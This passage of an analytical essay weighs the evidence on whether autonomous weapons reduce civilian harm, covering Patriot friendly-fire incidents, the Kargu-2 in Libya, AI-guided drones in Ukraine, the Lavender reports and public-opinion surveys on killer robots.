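The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They stopped at least eight, and none of the nine killed anyone in the coalition.

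Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American navy jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

Official inquiries into the Tornado's loss stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder, the device that identifies it as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired "in perceived self-defense", Aviation Week reported. The British defence ministry also suspected the transponder, but it named Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors too, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The ministry said the battery was in "autonomous mode", which referred to its communications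 and didn't mean that it fired by itself.

The Defense Science Board criticized how people and software worked together. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

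Because a crew fired, the Tornado case is evidence about people who supervise software, not about weapons that operate without people. The crew could have held fire but had little reason to doubt what the screen showed. The board wanted operators to have more control. But its findings don't show that the software did more harm than good, since nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed, or how many friendly aircraft a crew without the software would have shot down. The board admitted that it often lacked the data to identify the exact causes.

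### What the UN panel found in Libya

In 2021, news stories suggested that an autonomous weapon had hunted down people for the first time. The stories relied on two paragraphs of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Those paragraphs describe a 2020 offensive in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

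The panel found that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of an arms embargo. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed a person. Its use of "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting, and "programmed to" describes what a weapon could do. The Verge pointed out, in an article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, that a crew can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. The Verge also took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the panel was referring to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

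The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is weak evidence, because a company may want to boast about autonomy to a customer and play it down after a scandal. But the panel's evidence was thin as well. For its account of how the fighting changed, it cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, social media and its own analysis. Its members travelled to Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. They were investigating smuggled arms, so they had little reason to find out which mode a particular drone was in when it exploded.

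The Libyan case is decent evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous reached a battlefield, but it doesn't show how accurately the weapon selected targets.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Much more information comes from Ukraine, where drones cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties around the front line, according to CFR, an American think tank. An autonomous weapon there would therefore often replace a drone pilot rather than a rifleman.

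Pilots typically steer small drones into their targets using the view from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone arrives, so engineers have developed software that takes over for the last part of the flight. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding in abandoned warehouses. After two pilots lost ordinary drones to jamming, a third, called Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, which can finish its attack unaided. His navigator compared the camera image with a map and confirmed it was the right building. Lipa flicked a switch to give the software control, and the drone lost contact with the crew as it dived. It hit the wall of the building, but nobody could tell whether any Russians were hurt.

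Two people chose the warehouse and decided to attack it, so the Bumblebee did not select the target. Nobody could call off the attack during the final dive, but the same is true of an ordinary missile. This kind of guidance takes control away from people for a few seconds, compared with hours after they launch a tank-hunter.

The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. It puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary small drones and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. It also estimates that an attack needs one or two drones with autonomous navigation, instead of eight or nine without it. These estimates are consistent, since a drone that succeeds one time in nine needs nine attempts on average. But both come from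 the same interviews, with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers who sell the equipment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Even accurate hit rates can mislead. CSIS describes the precision of these strikes as "not very high", because Ukrainian forces count on landing within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point. A radius that is reasonable for a tank in a field may be dangerous for a car in a street. A low hit rate can also partly reflect restraint. Army Technology reports that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, may miss as much as 80 per cent of the time, and mentions that some drones never find a suitable target. If a pilot sees only civilians and lets the battery run out, the flight lowers the hit rate even though the pilot acted well.

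CSIS concluded that weapons able to find, select and attack targets by themselves were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield, and that people still decided whether to attack. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

### Two hits out of three

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, tested automatic drone guidance under the same rules for every manufacturer. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each of the seven companies taking part had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six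 passed and received recommendations for procurement.

A trial like this is better evidence than an interview, because every drone faces the same task and a company can fail. But the pass mark was lenient, so the trial could weed out very poor drones but couldn't reliably tell a mediocre one from a good one. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time passes about 90 per cent of the time.

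The scenario, as the ministry described it, contained no civilian vehicles, so a drone that chased any wheeled vehicle could have passed. The trial tested whether the drone could pursue and hit a vehicle, which matters a great deal to an army under attack, but not whether it could avoid attacking the wrong one. The ministry said that a person still decides to use force. If so, the pilot is supposed to prevent such attacks.

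The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts hits, so it would rise tenfold if the army flew ten times as many of these drones at the same hit rate. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI-based systems for attacking targets and that over 200 companies make AI drones, so much of the increase probably comes from wider use.

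Other percentages from the war are even weaker evidence of a humanitarian gain. Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had automated 95 per cent of the process of destroying a Russian Shahed attack drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The figure measures how much of the work the software did, not how often it was right, and the target was an uncrewed drone. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, calculates that about 17 per cent of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in December 2025 hit something, or 28 per cent of those built to strike. A higher hit rate would mean more civilian deaths if Russia aimed the drones at blocks of flats.

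### Drones that look for their own targets

CSIS's finding that fully autonomous weapons were absent from Ukraine may no longer hold. In 2026 Ukraine began to rely on the Hornet, a drone that flies far behind the front and crashes into its target. Janes (2026), a publisher of defence intelligence, says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

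*Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC report in which Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, explained how Ukraine uses Hornet drones. Ukraine can launch hundreds of them "towards a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as the drones find them. The manufacturer or the army had trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Recent attacks had struck supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea.

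If nobody approves the individual strike, this is a real example of the tank-hunter. But "AI guidance and targeting" might also cover attacks in which a crew chose the target by video link and the software only kept it in view. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

Experts also use the word "autonomous" differently. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because an operator can guide the drone to the target area before it searches for and identifies the target on its own. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that then attacks without further approval is an autonomous weapon, even if an operator guided it to the area.

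Russia is moving in the same direction. An investigation relayed in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) found that some Russian drone designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. In November 2026, activists still said that armies had used such drones only in select instances, according to the Associated Press report on WFTV's website. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

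None of this shows how often a Hornet strikes the wrong lorry. Supply lorries are easier to confuse with civilian vehicles than tanks are, and footage of Russian military vehicles is of little use in training software to recognise the civilian ones it should ignore. The expert who spoke to UNN warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, though he was describing a risk rather than a recorded accident. Battlefield reports can establish that an army uses a weapon and roughly how much, but they are a poor record of the weapon's errors because the army that launched it is usually the source and the wreckage lies on the enemy's side.

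### Twenty combatants in a crowd of a thousand

A weapon that searches for people instead of vehicles has the same problem as the detector in the town where few people were armed. If its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians, then in a crowd of 1,000 with 20 combatants it flags 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so only 28 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. Software that flagged nobody would be more accurate overall, because it would be right about 980 people instead of 950.

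For 95 per cent of the people it flags to be combatants, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian, so it would have to classify about 99.9 per cent of civilians correctly. Better steering would not make up for identifying people less accurately. The table shows the average number of people hit if the weapon attacks everyone the software flags, at the low hit rate CSIS gives for ordinary drones and at the high rate it gives for improved ones. These figures exclude bystanders.

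| The software is right about | Guidance hits 20% of the time | Guidance hits 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of civilians | 4 combatants, 10 civilians | 15 combatants, 39 civilians |
| 99.9% of civilians | 4 combatants, 0.2 civilians | 15 combatants, 0.8 civilians |

In the first row, quadrupling the hit rate also quadruples the number of civilians hit, but in the second row the same improvement causes almost no harm.

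Real software would misidentify some kinds of people more often than others. It might almost never flag a small child but often flag a man carrying a spade, so a single average error rate could obscure a serious danger to farmers. Even software that always selected the right target could cause many deaths, because a warhead that explodes beside the right man in a crowd will hit the people around him.

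### Recognising a man who has given up

In April 2026, Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) points out that unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous. In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control. A soldier can surrender to a machine if someone watching through its camera understands what raised hands mean.

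An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender on its own. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, a 2023 paper, notes that this is difficult because most people whom the law protects on a battlefield carry no red cross or other sign. The weapon would have to infer their status from injuries, medical supplies or behaviour. The Decoder reports that AI models in Ukraine can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. But a wounded infantryman looks very much like an able-bodied one, so a weapon whose model identifies infantry accurately could still attack him.

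Published results of tests on whether a weapon's software can recognise civilians, or people who are surrendering or wounded, are hard to find. Armies may have run such tests in secret, perhaps as part of their legal reviews, but outsiders can't use those results to judge whether the weapons would deliver the promised benefits.

Researchers have also tested large language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures their targeting choices against the laws of war and American military thresholds for acceptable civilian casualties. *WARBENCH* (2026) puts commercial models through extreme military scenarios to find where they overlook international law. Such tests can show whether a model makes lawful choices in a simulation, but not whether a drone's software would detect, through smoke and a cheap camera, that the man in front of it has dropped his rifle.

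### Twenty seconds for each target

Reports about Lavender, the Israeli decision-support system, are better evidence about human review than about autonomous weapons, although they often appear in arguments about such weapons. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of several hundred results had found it wrong about one time in ten. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts had to examine targets independently.

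If the officers' account is right and the checked sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. A reviewer who checks only a target's sex will catch very few of these errors. In the crowd of 1,000, a reviewer who recognised four out of five wrongly flagged civilians would reduce their number from 49 to about 10. A reviewer who approved whatever the software proposed would leave all 49 flagged, even though a person would formally have decided every attack.

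This weakens the assumption that keeping a person in the loop preserves human agency. Like the drone crew in Kabul, someone with 20 seconds and no independent information can refuse to kill but will seldom see a reason to. Removing the reviewer may still be worse than keeping one, because an army could instead give reviewers more time and better information.

The officers also told Abraham that commanders had allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. If so, people decided to put those civilians at risk, and better target recognition would not have saved them.

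### The comparison nobody has published

To show that autonomous weapons choose lawful targets more reliably than people, someone would have to test both on the same scenes. The Ukrainian trial could serve as a model. The organisers could place farm lorries, ambulances and actors with raised hands alongside the armoured vehicle. Pilots would choose the targets on half the flights and software on the other half, all with dummy warheads. The organisers would then count the wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets for each.

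Three attempts per drone would be too few. If a weapon makes no wrongful attacks in 300 independent trials, its designers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would make fewer than one per 100 trials under the same conditions. Much of the testing could use recorded video, which is cheaper than flying. Manufacturers' own results can help show what a design can do, but manufacturers choose which results to publish, so outsiders would need to choose the test scenes and keep them secret until the test.

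Even if the machines convincingly outperformed humans, that would show only that they choose better. Determining whether they reduce total civilian harm would require comparing whole campaigns, which is difficult because armies send different weapons to different places. If Hornets kill few civilians on remote supply roads while piloted drones kill more in towns, the difference may be due more to location than to the software.

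A drone that attacks after jamming cuts its radio link can't send back a picture of its last seconds, so the army itself may not know what the drone hit unless a second drone is filming, as one was at Borysivka.

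## What people say they would accept

One approach is to ask people how much safer a machine would have to be before they preferred it to a human. Their answers could help gauge how much a soldier's freedom to refrain from killing is worth for its own sake, which counting mistakes and acts of mercy can't show. A few researchers have come close to asking this question, but most pollsters ask only whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons.

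Polls matter to the legal argument too. The Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban argue that using weapons most people reject would violate the clause. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note in *Algorithmic Aversion* that interpretations of the clause differ, but public conscience has influenced negotiations to prohibit other weapons.

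### Sixty-one per cent against

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that about 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Opposition was higher among people with military ties than among the general public, and highest among active-duty troops, whom the weapons would protect. The troops' opposition may reflect what they know about war, but they may also dislike the idea of a machine taking their jobs.

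The polling company Ipsos later put a similar question to 18,795 people in 26 countries and explained how the weapons would differ from today's drones. According to its report *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 per cent opposed using them in war and 22 per cent supported it. Opinion varied a good deal between countries, with 50 per cent in favour and 37 per cent against in India, and an even split of 41 per cent each in Israel.

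Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Amnesty International, which campaigns for a ban, reported that 66 per cent of opponents thought the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and that 54 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable. At least a fifth of opponents must have given both reasons, since the two figures add up to 120 per cent.

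Two-thirds of 61 per cent is about 40 per cent of everyone polled. The share whose minds no humanitarian gain would change is probably smaller. Ipsos didn't ask what people would think if the machines killed fewer civilians, and someone can believe that a line is worth crossing to save enough lives. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 per cent of opponents feared technical malfunctions, a fear that better machines might remove.

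### Changing the alternative

People are more willing to accept autonomous weapons when they have a reason to want them. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two experiments with Americans. Participants were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

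Saving soldiers is a humanitarian gain, but defenders of autonomous weapons usually promise a different one. Simpson and Müller would not let an army save its own soldiers by putting villagers at greater risk. Someone who approves of a weapon because it protects American troops may or may not agree.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's wording encouraged people to think about usefulness and left out moral concerns. Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He accepted that her survey had shown widespread opposition and described it as the starting point for his own work.

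Both kinds of question can mislead. Someone who hears only that a robot will choose whom to kill may picture a robot from a film, and someone who hears only that it will save troops has little reason to consider anything else. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, warn that polls can prime people's emotions or make the machines sound human. A fairer question would describe both the expected gain and the loss critics fear.

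### A slightly safer drone

Rosendorf and colleagues came closer to measuring how much safety people want in return. They gave 999 American adults one of five versions of a story about a United Nations-mandated operation against insurgents. A commander had to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one, and participants said which they preferred. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target, and in whether the story made military leaders explicitly responsible for civilian deaths.

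Participants initially had a substantial aversion to the autonomous drone, but many more of them preferred it when they learned that its risk of misidentification was even slightly lower than the other drone's. Making the leaders responsible had no such effect. Perhaps people already assumed that the commander would answer for civilian deaths, or cared more about preventing them than about having someone to blame. A follow-up survey of the same participants found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to oppose the weapons.

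These answers imply something about how much weight people give to the loss of human agency, which was L in the earlier formula for the standard of proof. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that drone pilots strike the wrong target in 5 of every 100 attacks, that autonomous drones do so in 4, and that each mistake kills three civilians. Using autonomous drones for 100 attacks would then save three lives. Someone who prefers them for that reason gives the loss of human agency in all 100 attacks less weight than three lives. Someone who would refuse them at 2 mistakes but accept them at 1 gives it a weight of between nine and twelve lives.

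On this reasoning, many of the Americans gave the loss little weight. That counts against Leveringhaus's demand for a high gain, but less than it first appears, because the researchers tested worries about errors, responsibility and dignity, not mercy. People who thought only about hitting the wrong target may not have considered that a pilot could decide to spare the intended one. If the story had included a sleeping tank crew, some might have asked for a larger gain.

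The experiment also can't show how many people would reject the autonomous drone however safe it was. Each participant saw only one version, so the results show how groups differed, not when any individual would switch. Researchers could find out by asking each person to choose repeatedly, starting with equal risks and improving the machine until it never hit a civilian. Anyone who still chose the pilot at that point would be rejecting the drone regardless of its accuracy.

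Even a person who switched immediately might believe that something was lost. If researchers ask only which drone people prefer, they can't distinguish those who see no loss from those who see one and accept it. They would also have to ask respondents whether anything about the option they chose still bothered them.

The effect of accuracy doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested the same basic idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Earlier experiments had often used a terrorist group as the enemy, which might have inflated support, so this study used either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the kind of enemy made no significant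 difference. Support was highest in China.

How far opinion will move as the technology improves depends on why people object. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they care about what the weapons are or what they do. Someone who objects because machines make mistakes should be open to a more accurate machine, but someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill has no reason to care about its error rate.

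### "Never", and yet appropriate

A survey from early 2026 suggests that few people hold the second view as firmly as their words imply. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) used answers Ipsos collected from 9,000 internet users in nine countries. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

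The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. If they had treated the two statements as exact opposites, each country's two averages would have added up to 8. They added up to about 10 in Britain and nearly 11 in Taiwan.

The averages also limit how many people can have rejected the defence system completely. If the average rating is m and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, is s, the share of people who chose 1 can't be greater than

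s² / (s² + (m − 1)²).

For Britain, m is 3.89 and s is 1.94, so at most 31 per cent of those who rated the system can have called it "not at all appropriate". The last column of the table gives this limit for five of the countries.

| Country | Average agreement that machines should never decide | Average rating of the autonomous system | Most who can have chosen "not at all appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
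| Britain | 6.13 | 3.89 | 31% |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 27% |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 | 26% |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 | 23% |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 | 10% |

Anyone whom no gain could persuade would presumably choose the lowest rating, since the question mentioned no gain. But a pacifist, or someone who merely thought the system would malfunction, might choose it too. The true share of immovable people among those who gave a rating is therefore probably well below these limits. The share in the whole population could be higher, because between 10 and 25 per cent of each country's sample gave no rating. If everyone in the British sample who gave no rating were also immovable, the limit there would be 47 per cent.

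The wording probably explains part of the gap between the principle and the rating. "Defence system" sounds protective, and "enemy units" may suggest tanks or missiles more than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have revealed more of the moral opposition. It is also easy for people to agree with a principle when nobody has mentioned what they might have to give up for it.

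Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support for the autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to autonomous weapons predicted rejection of it. Jungherr and colleagues measured this belief by asking, among other things, whether AI would expand the economy and help political parties communicate with voters. Neither benefit affects whether it is wrong for a machine to kill a soldier. A poll might therefore show more support for autonomous weapons after a successful year for chatbots, even if people had learned nothing new about war.

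### Blaming the pilot for stopping

In one set of experiments, psychologists asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that could either strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Most participants who were willing to judge the machines morally thought that all three should launch the strike. But they blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, a difference that didn't appear in the same way for the machines. The researchers concluded that launching seemed easier for the pilot to justify because superiors in the chain of command had approved the strike.

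A pilot who expects blame for stopping has a reason not to stop, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that a human at the controls will show restraint. The sergeant at Anzio would have understood the participants' reaction. But this case differs from Orwell's, because the pilot would be protecting a child at the risk of other people's lives, not sparing an enemy out of pity.

The results also complicate the argument about responsibility, because many people are prepared to blame a machine. This suggests that they don't always see a responsibility gap where philosophers do. But blaming a drone doesn't make it responsible, and it would make matters worse if it distracted people from the officer who launched the drone.

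### What disgust can show

In 2019 António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus warns against relying on disgust, which he calls the "Yuck factor". People may find something disgusting when nothing is wrong with it, or feel no disgust at something that poses a moral problem. He adds that even if a weapon is repugnant, it doesn't follow that the law should ban it.

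He is right that disgust alone proves little, but it would be hard to do without moral reactions altogether. His own argument depends partly on readers feeling that Orwell did well not to shoot. A reaction is better evidence when it persists after people learn new facts and when they can connect it to a reason they would accept in other cases. The experiments on accuracy test whether it persists. If someone's aversion disappears when they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes, it was probably a fear of mistakes. If it remains, there is more reason to look for some other wrong, though the person may simply dislike robots.

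Public attitudes matter more on Sparrow's conventional account of respect, because they help determine what an act expresses. If an officer knows that the target's family will take the use of a robot as an insult, the officer has a moral reason to use something else, even if the family's belief has no deeper justification.

The polls only weakly support Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons express contempt for the people they kill. A person can oppose the weapons because they might malfunction, or because only rich countries could afford them, without sharing that view. Even those who say that machines should not be allowed to kill may be objecting to the danger of letting them. To test the claim, pollsters would need to ask whether being killed by a robot insults the person who dies, and whether it does so more than being killed by a missile.

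Opinions also differ between countries. In the Ipsos poll, 65 per cent of Peruvians opposed such weapons, while half of Indians supported them. If the meaning of the act depends on local attitudes, launching the same weapon might be more disrespectful to Peruvians than to Indians. An officer could take such differences into account, but they are an awkward basis for a worldwide prohibition.

Even a convention that deserves respect can be outweighed. A rescuer who would normally take off her shoes before entering a mosque may keep them on, without showing contempt, if someone is bleeding inside. Some conventions deserve little deference at all. If the soldiers of some army thought it degrading to be shot by a woman, their enemies would have no duty to keep women out of the fighting. Aversion to killing by machine is more reasonable than that, but if its force comes only from being widespread,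 saving lives should normally outweigh it. The Americans who switched to a slightly more accurate drone seem to have agreed.

### Asking the people underneath

Nearly all of these answers come from people who would neither launch the weapons nor live where they are used. Someone in Madrid can reject the autonomous drone without making any village more dangerous, or accept it without any risk that it will mistake them for a fighter. Jungherr and colleagues note that their survey left out people in active conflict zones, including Ukraine.

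Living near a threat doesn't have a consistent effect on opinion. Finland and Taiwan both fear powerful neighbours, yet Taiwan's average rating of the autonomous system was well above the middle of the scale and Finland's was only slightly above it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more likely to support military AI in general. They may have been thinking of weapons that would defend them rather than of an enemy's drones flying over their homes.

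According to Sparrow, the writer Brian Williams claims that people in Pakistan's tribal areas, who really were at risk, preferred American drones to the Pakistani army. Sparrow regards such consent as coerced. In *Robots and respect* he accepts that it is "unsettling" to suggest that critics who speak for the villagers' rights would ignore what the villagers say they want. He answers that the appeal to their wishes is persuasive because of the lower number of deaths, and that calling it consent adds nothing to the argument.

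This answer succeeds against an army that uses the villagers' preference to justify attacking. A robber can't excuse himself by saying his victim chose to hand over her watch instead of her purse. But if the army has a sufficient reason to attack and will do so anyway, the villagers' wishes seem to matter for reasons beyond the number of deaths. Suppose soldiers and machines would kill the same number of villagers, and nearly all the villagers would rather face soldiers, because a soldier might listen when someone shouts that there are children inside. An army that ignored this preference would treat them with less respect than it could, even though nobody's risk of death had changed.

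Villagers' preference between soldiers and machines is also evidence about how dangerous each is. People who have lived through attacks by both may know which destroys more houses, although they may never have seen the alternatives that the army rejected. Interviewers would have to protect villagers from reprisals and include people who stayed as well as those who fled. They could describe a soldier who might show mercy or might panic, and a machine that would do neither, then ask which the villagers would rather face and how much safer the other would have to be to change their minds.
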